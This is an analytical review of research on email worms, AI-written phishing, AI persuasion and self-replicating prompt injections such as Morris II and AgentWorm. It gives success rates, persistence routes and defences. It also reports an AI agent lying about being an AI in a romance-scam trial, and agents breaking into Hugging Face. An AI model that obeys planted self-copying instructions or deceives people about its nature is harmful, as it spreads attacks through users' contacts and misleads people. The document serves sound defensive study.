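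A trial by researchers at ETH Zurich suggests that training can backfire. It followed about 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months, and those who saw a training page after clicking went on to click more often than those who did not. The researchers suspected that the page had made people overconfident. Their second trial, published in 2024, found that most of the benefit of training came from regular reminders of the danger, and little from the content of the lessons, according to a review of the research by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Such reminders would have to continue in order to help. The same review describes a 2020 study in which people were still better at spotting fraudulent emails four months after training, but not after six.

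*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result among recent large studies. The researchers sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies during 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

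Halving the opening rate would stop any worm with an R below 2. But the study had no untrained group, and different emails went out in different months. The emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix could account for much of the fall. Tóth and colleagues also credited the training for the roughly 70% of people who fell for one email and never fell for another, but that result would be likely without any training. If everyone had received ten emails and had a 5.1% chance of falling for each, which was the study's average, about 78% of those who fell for any would have fallen for only one.

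Repeat clicking is a poor measure for another reason. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 employees of an American university. Someone who had clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but the click and the training page together raised the chance of clicking again by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious message.

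The content of training may therefore matter more than the large trials suggest. But Hydari and colleagues also point out that the training gains in earlier studies may fade with time and may not carry over to messages that use different tricks.

Across the research, training changes what people know much more reliably than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, which is compatible with either a large benefit or none. Some of the behaviour studies relied on people's own reports, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*.

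Teaching people to report messages may be a better use of the time, because one report can protect everyone else. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that drew both reports and clicks, and found that nine were reported before anyone clicked, typically by about half an hour. A security team that acted within that time could remove the remaining copies before anyone clicked. But trained employees did not report significantly more often than untrained ones, so the benefit depends on a few alert people and a fast response.

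### Why the worms declined

Several of these changes happened over the same few years, and nobody tested their effects separately, so any explanation of the decline relies on timing and on the exceptions. The timing rules out sender authentication as the main cause. Training is also unlikely to be the main cause, since even today's programmes have small effects, and the public was still opening Mydoom's attachments in 2004.

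Attachment blocking fits the timing fairly well, given the years it took to reach most computers. Sobig.F and Mydoom came three and four years after the Outlook update, when many people still used older software or mail programs without similar restrictions. As people replaced these and providers began to filter on their own servers, fewer and fewer users could run a worm sent as an attachment. Protecting the best-connected users first might have had the same effect sooner, but blocking eventually covered almost everyone, so there was no need to choose whom to protect.

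Another common explanation is that criminals found quieter ways to make money. De Guzman wanted free internet access, and many early worm authors seem to have wanted attention. By 2003, criminals could make money from infected computers. Versions of Sobig turned them into relays for spam, and Mydoom left a back door that let others take control. Criminals who profit from an infected computer don't want its owner to notice, and an outbreak that makes the evening news leads to an antivirus signature within a day. A criminal who already controls thousands of computers can also send lures from them, without making each new victim's computer email the owner's friends.

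This account is plausible but incomplete, because the profit motive did not stop criminals from spreading malware through trust where that still worked. The criminals behind Emotet and the Brazilian WhatsApp worm of 2025 wanted money, and both programs spread through their victims' contacts.

The later outbreaks also tend to support the blocking explanation. The Google Docs worm of 2017 had no attachment, and the Brazilian worm did not use email. Both therefore avoided the filters that had made older worms impractical, and people again trusted messages from someone they knew. If greater caution had ended the email worms, these later worms should have spread less well.

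Another possible cause of the decline is that a few companies now handle much of the world's mail. Google ended the 2017 outbreak within an hour because every affected account was on its own system, so it could cut off the attacker's application for all of them at once. In May 2000, thousands of separate administrators each had to install a filter. It is hard to say how much this concentration contributed, since a provider that stops an outbreak in its first minutes may never announce it.

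## How well AI systems persuade and impersonate people

In the phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, the choice of lure mattered far more than training did. A language model can write a separate lure for every recipient and keep talking to someone who hesitates. Researchers have been testing both abilities on people since 2023. The phishing trials count clicks on a link, which is a smaller step than running a program, and the conversation trials mostly measure opinions or small donations.

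### Emails tailored to each recipient

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared how 101 people responded to four kinds of email. The researchers recruited students and others through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered a five-dollar gift card, and said they would send targeted marketing emails. The participants did not know that the emails imitated phishing or that the researchers tracked clicks.

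The researchers divided the participants at random into groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary spam message, reworked until mail programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked the link. Another received an invitation, written by human experts, to join research projects, and 54% clicked. For the next group, an automated tool compiled a profile of each person from the web, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on the profile. Again 54% clicked. When a person could correct the tool's work before it sent the email, 56% clicked.

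With groups this small, each of the higher rates has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. The trial shows that the tailored emails did better than spam, but the AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a new one for each person. Participants had already told the researchers their university and field, which helped the tool find the right person. But only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, so some of the others may never have read the email.

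The saving in labour is clearer. Researching and writing to one target took about 34 minutes by hand, while the tool did both for about four cents. The journal version of the trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates, so those rates still describe the models of 2024.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported an earlier experiment in which 30 to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79% for emails designed by people. The two experiments used different emails and participants, so better models may explain only part of the change.

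### Older volunteers in California

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. MediaPost reports that Reuters journalists had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. The chatbots also advised on the best time of day to send them, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

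The researchers sent each volunteer between one and three emails, 268 in total, with lures such as free coffee in aid of a charity. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, a rate of about 4.5% per email.

Nobody in this trial received an email written by a person, so the trial can't show whether the AI made the lures more effective. The 11% also reflects the reporters' selection as well as the AI's writing. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Heiding and Lermen call the twelve "compromised", but the link led only to an explanation of the study.

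### A trial on 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials of tailored phishing, at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The researchers started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees, and a web search found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Language models running on the researchers' own computers summarised the results and wrote an individual email to each of 3,310 of these people, often about a conference or a possible collaboration. A senior researcher wrote to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

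Everyone else received a generic email, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by language models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the emails that the models tailored, because for that group they divided clicks by emails sent. They conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate. That overstates its effect, because most people in the generic groups had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. For example, more of the emails to them bounced, so more of the remaining addresses may have belonged to people who rarely read their mail.

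The same trial allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information available. The click rate averaged about 6% across those groups, so tailoring raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Chance alone would still be unlikely to produce an increase that large.

The researcher did more than twice as well as the models, whereas Heiding and colleagues had found no difference. The models faced a stronger human competitor in Braunschweig, where the researcher wrote to each target individually. They were also weaker models, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used free ones that an attacker could run privately, and did little to optimise them. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on what such an attack could achieve.

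The university had told its employees that a phishing exercise was coming and sent them training material a week before it began, which probably lowered the rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, so the trial didn't measure how many would otherwise have reached people.

The researchers were surprised that only 6.3% of the people with the most public information clicked on a tailored email, compared with more than 12% of those with less. The models used slightly less of the longer profiles in the emails, but the difference was too small to explain much of the gap. People with a large public presence may be more cautious because they receive more unsolicited invitations. If they also have the largest address books, their caution would slow a worm more than you would expect from the average click rate, though nobody has checked this.

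All these emails came from strangers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial in which roughly 9,000 employees of an educational organisation received emails that posed as internal messages. The AI-written emails worked at least as well as human-written ones, but according to Czybik and colleagues, the trial used fixed templates. None of these trials combined a tailored message with a sender the recipient knew. An AI agent in control of a victim's mailbox could combine them.

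### Changing opinions and winning donations

A persuader has more chances to change someone's mind in a conversation than in a single email. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading language models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

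The language models shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. After another eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points.

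The advantage seems to come from speed. The models replied in under a second with almost 300 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, they did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing the models also cut their checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the change in opinion, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

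An AI system's ability to persuade matters to a worm mainly after someone replies, because a lure like the one in ILOVEYOU has room for only a sentence or two. A message that made dozens of claims about an attachment would look odd.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a one-pound bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

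Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of participants who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. How eagerly a victim opens an attachment doesn't affect whether a worm spreads, so the six-point difference is the better comparison.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading would do little to protect people from a worm, which needs someone to act only once.

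Tailoring mattered less in this kind of persuasion than in phishing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better, while another found only small effects. But tailoring serves a different purpose in phishing. A phisher mentions the recipient's research to make the message seem genuine, which someone arguing about housing policy doesn't need to do.

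### From agreement to installing an app

A person can become ten points more supportive of a policy without giving anything up or trusting the speaker. The donors in the last experiment gave away money they had just received, to a charity they could recognise, through the study's own website. By contrast, someone who runs a program or grants access to an account has to believe that the sender is genuine and the request is safe. They may also have to ignore a warning, and their mail provider may have removed the attachment before they see it.

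In other respects the attacker's job is easier. Opening a file takes a second and doesn't require anyone to give up a belief. Participants in the opinion experiments were paid to talk, typically for 14 minutes.

An AI system's success at changing people's opinions is weak evidence that it can get them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated. Conversations full of information, which changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

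*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial with the request most like a worm's. The paper is about romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of volunteers agreed to the AI's request, and 18% agreed to the human's.

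The difference comes to about six people. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partner recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs, whereas real scammers have more practice and more at stake. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial skipped the stage at which most people would ignore a stranger.

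The study offers a rare look at how an AI agent responds to suspicion. One volunteer asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer. It replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it said it was forgetful, and that excuse was accepted. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, which suggests that they had noticed clues and explained them away.

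Gressel and colleagues had instructed the agent to deny being an AI. They later gave three commercial models the same instruction and asked them five direct questions about whether they were AIs, 20 times each. The models never disclosed that they were.

Scammers already use AI for part of their work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and the gangs left the final theft to their most experienced staff.

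### Cloned voices and faces

The agent in that trial played an invented person. An agent that imitated someone the target knows could exploit existing trust, as ILOVEYOU did by sending emails from real accounts.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) describes two studies from which the researchers concluded that people are bad at detecting cloned voices. In one study, participants heard 44 pairs of voices saying different things and judged whether both came from the same person. Some pairs combined a real speaker's voice with an AI clone of it, and the researchers did not tell participants that any voice might be artificial. In the other study, participants heard one clip at a time, half of them artificial, and judged whether each was real.

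Asking listeners to judge a speaker's identity without warning them that the voice may be artificial is closer to a real fraud, since few people who answer the telephone wonder whether the caller is a machine. But matching two recordings differs from recognising a parent or a manager, because someone who knows the speaker may notice a wrong word or a missing joke, and can ask a question that a recording can't answer.

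In early 2024, a finance employee at the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing. The fraudsters then overcame this doubt with a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to take part, and the employee transferred 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about 25 million US dollars). According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake.

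People often check a strange email with a call, and the fraudsters had faked the call as well. They prepared it for one company and a very large sum, so the case doesn't show that anyone could do the same for each of a worm's recipients. Simpler fake calls are common, however. Most of the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described short video calls with a swapped face, which the gangs used to reassure victims that the person in the photographs was real.

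Neither the voice studies nor these frauds show whether a model can copy a particular friend's writing style. Emotet's operators avoided having to imitate anyone's style by quoting the victim's real correspondence. An AI agent with access to a mailbox would have years of the owner's messages to imitate, but we can only guess how much the imitation would add to the effect of the owner's name and address.

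### Clicks and the reproduction number

The phishing trials measured only the share of recipients who click, which is one part of the opening rate p in R = k × p. If c is that share, and q is the share of those who click who then run a program or grant access, then p = c × q. An outbreak can grow only if each victim's account reaches more than 1/(c × q) people.

Heiding and colleagues needed a similar number to estimate the profits of phishing and found no credible measurement. They borrowed conversion rates from marketing, the share of visitors to a website who go on to buy. The median was 2.35%, and averages for different industries ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. Using these for q gives the number of recipients a worm would need per victim:

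| Share of clickers who go on to act | If 54% click | If 10% click |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | about 310 | about 1,670 |
| 2.35% | about 80 | about 430 |
| 7.9% | about 23 | about 130 |
| 100% | about 2 | 10 |

The table shows that a click rate alone settles little. Marketing figures may be far too low for a convincing lure. At Indiana University, 72% of the students who received a message from a "friend" entered their passwords, so the share among those who clicked was at least 72%. Better evidence about q would narrow the range more than another trial that counts clicks.

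It is well established that AI-written messages can get a higher click rate than generic ones. The claim that AI would raise a worm's opening rate by the same factor is an inference. The models have at best matched skilled human writers, but they can tailor thousands of messages for a few cents each, which no human author of a worm could do.

AI also makes it easier to reach people who are in nobody's address book. The Braunschweig researchers collected addresses from the web and found something to say to about half the staff. Writing to strangers increases k, but the message no longer comes from someone the recipient knows. If that lowered p as much as it lowered the success rate at Indiana, a worm would need about four and a half times as many recipients to make up for it.

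An attacker who can write to any number of strangers has less reason to use a worm, though a hijacked account would still give the attacker its owner's name, past emails and its own email sending limit.

There is less evidence on how well AI systems answer doubts. Gressel and colleagues saw an agent overcome suspicion, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that models argue well in conversation. But the phishing trials counted clicks on links and did not compare emails alone with emails followed by a conversation. No one has measured how many hesitant recipients an AI could win over, and therefore how much its replies would add to p.

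Wording is easy to vary, since each tailored email in these trials was different. Heiding and Lermen argue that this variation makes filters based on known phishing text increasingly ineffective. Their argument is sound for those filters, but not for filters that block attachments by file type.

Models can also check emails for signs of deception. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to rule out a 10% false-alarm rate, which would make the filter unusable.

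If the copies vary, recipients could also judge each one afresh, so someone who receives several would be more likely to open at least one. None of these trials sent people enough different messages from known senders to test this.

None of these studies measured onward spread. The phishing links led to surveys, explanations or training pages, and the app in the WhatsApp trial did not contact anyone else. To estimate R directly, researchers would have to let a message spread from each person who fell for it to that person's real contacts, most of whom had never agreed to take part. The closest existing figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who reported one captured account for about every 1,800 coworkers who received a message. People probably wrote those 2018 messages without AI.

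## Instructions that copy themselves between AI assistants

An attacker may not have to persuade anyone if an AI assistant reads the mail. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from the rest. A prompt injection is text in that material that the system follows as if its user had written it. A self-replicating prompt is a prompt injection that also makes the system send the same text to other systems.

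Researchers tested self-copying instructions soon after chatbots gained access to tools. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) describes a mock email assistant. When the user asked it to check for new mail, it read a prepared message, looked up the user's contacts and wrote the same message to each of them. The researchers supplied the mailbox's responses, so the test didn't involve a real email program.

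### From one mailbox to the next

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed a fuller version and named it Morris II, after the Internet Worm of 1988. Their email assistant stores incoming messages. When the user wants help with a draft, the assistant searches for stored messages similar to the new one and gives them to the model as background.

The attacker sends an email containing the self-replicating prompt, and the assistant stores it. Days later, the user asks for a reply to somebody else, and the assistant's search happens to retrieve the attacker's email along with several others. The model follows the prompt, adding private details from the other emails to the draft and copying the prompt into it. The user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the cycle can start again.

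The table compares this with ILOVEYOU and with an agent that can send messages without its user.

| | ILOVEYOU | Assistant that writes drafts | Agent that sends messages itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off a received copy | The recipient opens the attachment | The assistant retrieves the stored email | The agent reads the message |
| What makes the next copy | The script | The language model | The language model |
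| Who chooses the recipients | The script, from the address book | The user | The agent |
| Who sends the copy | The script | The user | The agent |

ILOVEYOU needed a person to open it, but nobody had to approve what it sent. Morris II can spread without the recipient opening or believing anything. Such attacks are usually called "zero click", but Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the term means only that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. A user still has to ask for a draft, choose who gets it and send it, so Morris II can't write to a whole address book. An agent that sends its own messages removes these human steps.

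### Morris II in the Enron mailboxes

Cohen and colleagues built an email client and filled 20 mailboxes with real messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Each mailbox held 100 messages plus the worm, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the drafts. When the model received 20 stored messages as background and was writing a reply or expanding the user's own text, about one draft in five contained both an exact copy of the worm and some private information. The rate was lower when the user supplied only a subject line, because the search found the worm less often.

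The one-in-five rate is hard to apply elsewhere because the mailboxes were very small. A random pick of 20 messages out of 100 would include the worm one time in five. The search therefore seems to have retrieved the worm about as often as a random pick would, and the model copied it nearly every time it was retrieved. In a mailbox of 10,000 messages, a random pick of 20 would include it once in 500 drafts.

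An attacker could try to write an email that resembles many others. Cohen and colleagues tested several openings with a search that returned 70% of the mailbox. The search found the worm less than 20% of the time when it began with a greeting, and 77% of the time when it began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, which is only slightly better than the 70% expected by chance.

The spread of these instructions depends on how often assistants retrieve them, as the spread of email worms depended on how often people opened them. If the instructions are retrieved for one draft in five, R would exceed 1 only if each user sent more than five such drafts to people with the same kind of assistant. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the later conference version of the study, estimates much faster spread, with each infected client infecting 20 new ones within one to three days. That pace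 would also require many correspondents who use such assistants.

A separate test followed the worm through 20 hops from one assistant to the next. The researchers made sure every assistant had the worm among its background messages, so the test measured copying and not retrieval. The model copied the worm and leaked information more than 90% of the time for the first 11 hops. By the twentieth hop, the success rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other messages the model received. The rate stayed close to 100% throughout with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

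The worm sent the stolen information to the next recipient rather than to the attacker, so it could embarrass victims but could not easily be used to steal from them. In a version of the test that collected email addresses, the model invented between 26% and 37% of the addresses in the drafts.

### Cooperating agents

Some applications divide a task among several agents; one might read a document while others summarise, edit and write. Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated such groups in *Prompt Infection*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They put malicious text in made-up emails, PDFs and web pages, and compared a self-replicating prompt with one containing a single order for the first agent to pass on.

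When every agent could see the whole conversation, the self-replicating version generally worked better, by about 14% with GPT-4o and three times as well with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the conversation, its success rate was about 20% lower, but the non-replicating version rarely got past the second agent. In larger groups with a shared conversation, the non-replicating version did slightly better at the most complicated attack, which required several agents to find data and send it out, probably because the agents had less to reproduce.

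A more capable model can spread a worm more effectively. The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring the malicious text, but when it did follow the text, it made more accurate copies and carried out the rest of the attack more reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo often produced a damaged copy or did nothing.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns whose inhabitants, all run by GPT-4o, talked in random pairs. Each town started with one infected inhabitant. The infection reached all 10 inhabitants of the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 of the largest after about 10.7. The researchers concluded that it spread more efficiently in larger populations, but one would expect the same of anything that roughly doubles each turn.

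Each inhabitant recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that the model assigned. The infection took over the town only when its text received a very high score. Otherwise, the inhabitants stopped recalling it and it died out after about three turns. Copies of Morris II also had to be retrieved in order to spread.

### Worms on real agent software

Two studies from 2026 used software that people actually run, though on isolated test systems. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in March, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and connect to messaging services. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, by the project's own count.

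OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions whenever it starts. The worm's message contains an instruction to add text to that file. If the agent does so, it follows the new text after every restart and passes it on to other agents in shared channels. OpenClaw's default settings don't require a person to approve any of these steps. ILOVEYOU similarly used registry entries to run at start-up.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five language models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, ran the payload after a restart and passed the text on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these rates may not apply to agents that use those companies' models.

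The route made a large difference. An infected agent could recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, share a link to a web page, or send the text directly:

| Route | Success rate | Average chain, out of a maximum of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace add-on | 82% | 4.8 |
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Add-ons and web pages stayed the same from one agent to the next, but each model slightly reworded text that was sent directly, so its instructions became vaguer and less authoritative.

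An infected agent could also keep trying, with three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. This raised the success rate from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 48% to 56% with GLM-5. If the attempts had been independent, three would have succeeded at least 86% of the time with either model. Agents that resisted the first attempt were therefore harder than average to infect at the next.

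Zhang and colleagues estimated R at 4.2 for agents running MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for those running Kimi-K2.5. They multiplied each success rate by five, their guess at how many other agents each one would meet in a round of contact. The test channels contained no human conversation. The researchers expected slower spread in practice, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might notice the strange requests.

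The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans add-ons before installing them. The worm succeeded in 57% of trials there, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang used a worm to attack three open-source agent programs, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. The worm completed three hops on each program and also spread from one program to another. It needed no human action after the first message, because these agents run on a schedule, reread their task files and post updates. Zha and Wang also wrote text designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing, and reported that it kept its purpose better than ordinary text.

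Zha and Wang compared two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both complied 100% of the time. But Zha and Wang don't say how many trials they ran, so the study is better evidence that such a worm can cross between programs than of how often it would.

### Public products and real incidents

Commercial assistants have also followed instructions hidden in messages. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers emailed a Gmail account, and Google's Gemini assistant opened a web address that revealed the subject of another email. The researchers explain how an attacker might turn this into a worm by collecting the victim's contacts and sending them the same text, but they did not build one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists similar data leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025 and Gemini Enterprise in December 2025. It also classifies Zombie Agent, a January 2026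 attack on ChatGPT, as self-replicating, but gives no number of victims or hops.

Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, including incidents outside the laboratory. He cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious add-ons among 98,380 in two public registries, but notes that it did not show a self-propagating outbreak. He also describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which he says was not a self-replicating worm either.

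### Is it social engineering?

AgentWorm looks a lot like social engineering, though strictly that term covers only attacks on people. The request arrives as routine setup advice from another member of the channel, and if the agent doesn't comply at first, the sender adds reasons and claims more authority. Zhang and colleagues report that agents that complied had reasoned that they were making a legitimate update, a mistake a new employee might also make. Morris II resembles social engineering less, because its text is a peculiar set of orders that few people would obey.

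Self-copying instructions are not quite an exploit in the usual sense. The makers intended their assistants to read messages and act on plain-language instructions, though not to obey strangers. As with ILOVEYOU, there is no single faulty function to repair. The instructions also gain whatever permissions the assistant has, which is the problem Bishop described in programs that people run by mistake.

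AI assistants differ from human readers mainly in that they are more likely to share the same mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training, so a text that fools one copy will probably fool many, whereas one person's decision to open a love letter is a poor guide to what a stranger in another company will do. Matsuoka warns that such failures are correlated, and Nachenberg made a similar point in 2000 about computers running the same software. An attacker can also test a text privately on a copy of the model, which de Guzman could not do with his victims.

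The copies don't behave identically, though, because models choose their words with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues thought this randomness helped repeated attempts succeed with DeepSeek-V3.2. Shared training may help defenders too, since a company that corrects its model can protect all its users at once.

### Separating data from instructions

A self-replicating prompt is ordinary text, so mail providers can't block it by file type the way they block dangerous attachments. The nearest equivalent is to mark which text is data and keep the model from following instructions in it.

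Lee and Tiwari labelled each message from another agent with that agent's name. The labels alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. A special symbol inserted in the agents' text stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack. Using the symbol and labels together stopped every attack, and combining labels with an order never to change the user's instructions let 3% through. However, the researchers wrote these attacks by hand, and they warned that automatically generated ones might defeat such defences.

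Zhang and colleagues tested written warnings that OpenClaw users had published, which an owner can add with only a few lines in a file. Without warnings, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials with the four models used for this test. General advice to be careful lowered the success rate to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, though the difference between those two could be chance. Forbidding the agent to change its own files at anyone else's request lowered it to 37%. At that rate, if each agent met five others, R would still be about 1.9, and the success rate would have to fall below 20% to end an outbreak.

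Another approach is to look for copying. The detector that Cohen and colleagues built compares each draft with the messages the model had received and warns the user if too much of the text matches. In the main test, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm for about one legitimate draft in 66, or one every three days or so for someone who used the assistant for 20 emails a day. It adds little delay because it needs no second language model. It was less accurate on Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as Secretary of State, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker trying to avoid it.

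They also suggested storing only mail from known senders, but did not test the idea. It might keep out the attacker's first message, but later copies would come from people the user knows, as ILOVEYOU's did.

### Restricting tools

Zhang and colleagues tried two of OpenClaw's own settings. One restricts the commands an agent may run, and the other runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and discards any changes to its files afterwards.

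| Setting | Agent saved the text | Payload ran | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payload but hardly affected the spread, because the agent could still edit its instruction file and send messages. Such an agent would go on infecting others while its owner saw no damage.

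The sandbox stopped the worm completely, but it also prevents the agent from making any lasting changes to its files, including useful ones. The study did not measure this drawback. Few owners seem to accept it, or to know about the setting. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on the code-sharing site GitHub, none had the sandbox turned on. But many of these were templates or backups, so they may not reflect how most people run the program.

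Zha and Wang removed permissions from one of their three programs. An infected agent that could not send messages stayed infected but could not spread the worm, while one that could not write files could spread the worm but not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also made the agent much less useful.

Zha and Wang therefore designed a system that tracks text from outside. It stops the agent from saving such text and loading it again later while the agent can still take risky actions. Once the agent has read anything from outside, it also needs approval to send messages or run commands. They report that the system blocked every attack on the one program they tested and did not disrupt ordinary work, but they give no figures for the delay it caused. They also prove that the worm cannot persist if the software catches every relevant read and action. The rule would be a heavy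 burden for an email assistant, because its whole job is to read and answer messages from outside.

### Asking a person before sending

None of these studies measured how well human approval works. It might work against Morris II, because the copied text and the private details are visible in the draft, and a user who reads it before sending has a good chance of noticing them. This is an easier judgement than ILOVEYOU's victims faced, because users know what they meant to write. But people who rely on an assistant to save time may not read every draft to the end.

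Zhang and colleagues found one OpenClaw user who reported that the approval system took 20 to 30 minutes a day, which is the only evidence on how much time approvals take. Another user reported that permanently approving one harmless command had given the agent much wider permission than intended.

Approval reduces R by the share of infected messages that people stop, so it would not have to be perfect. With the R of 4.2 estimated for MiniMax-M2.5, people would have to stop about 76% of those messages to end an outbreak.

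## AI agents that tried to win people's cooperation

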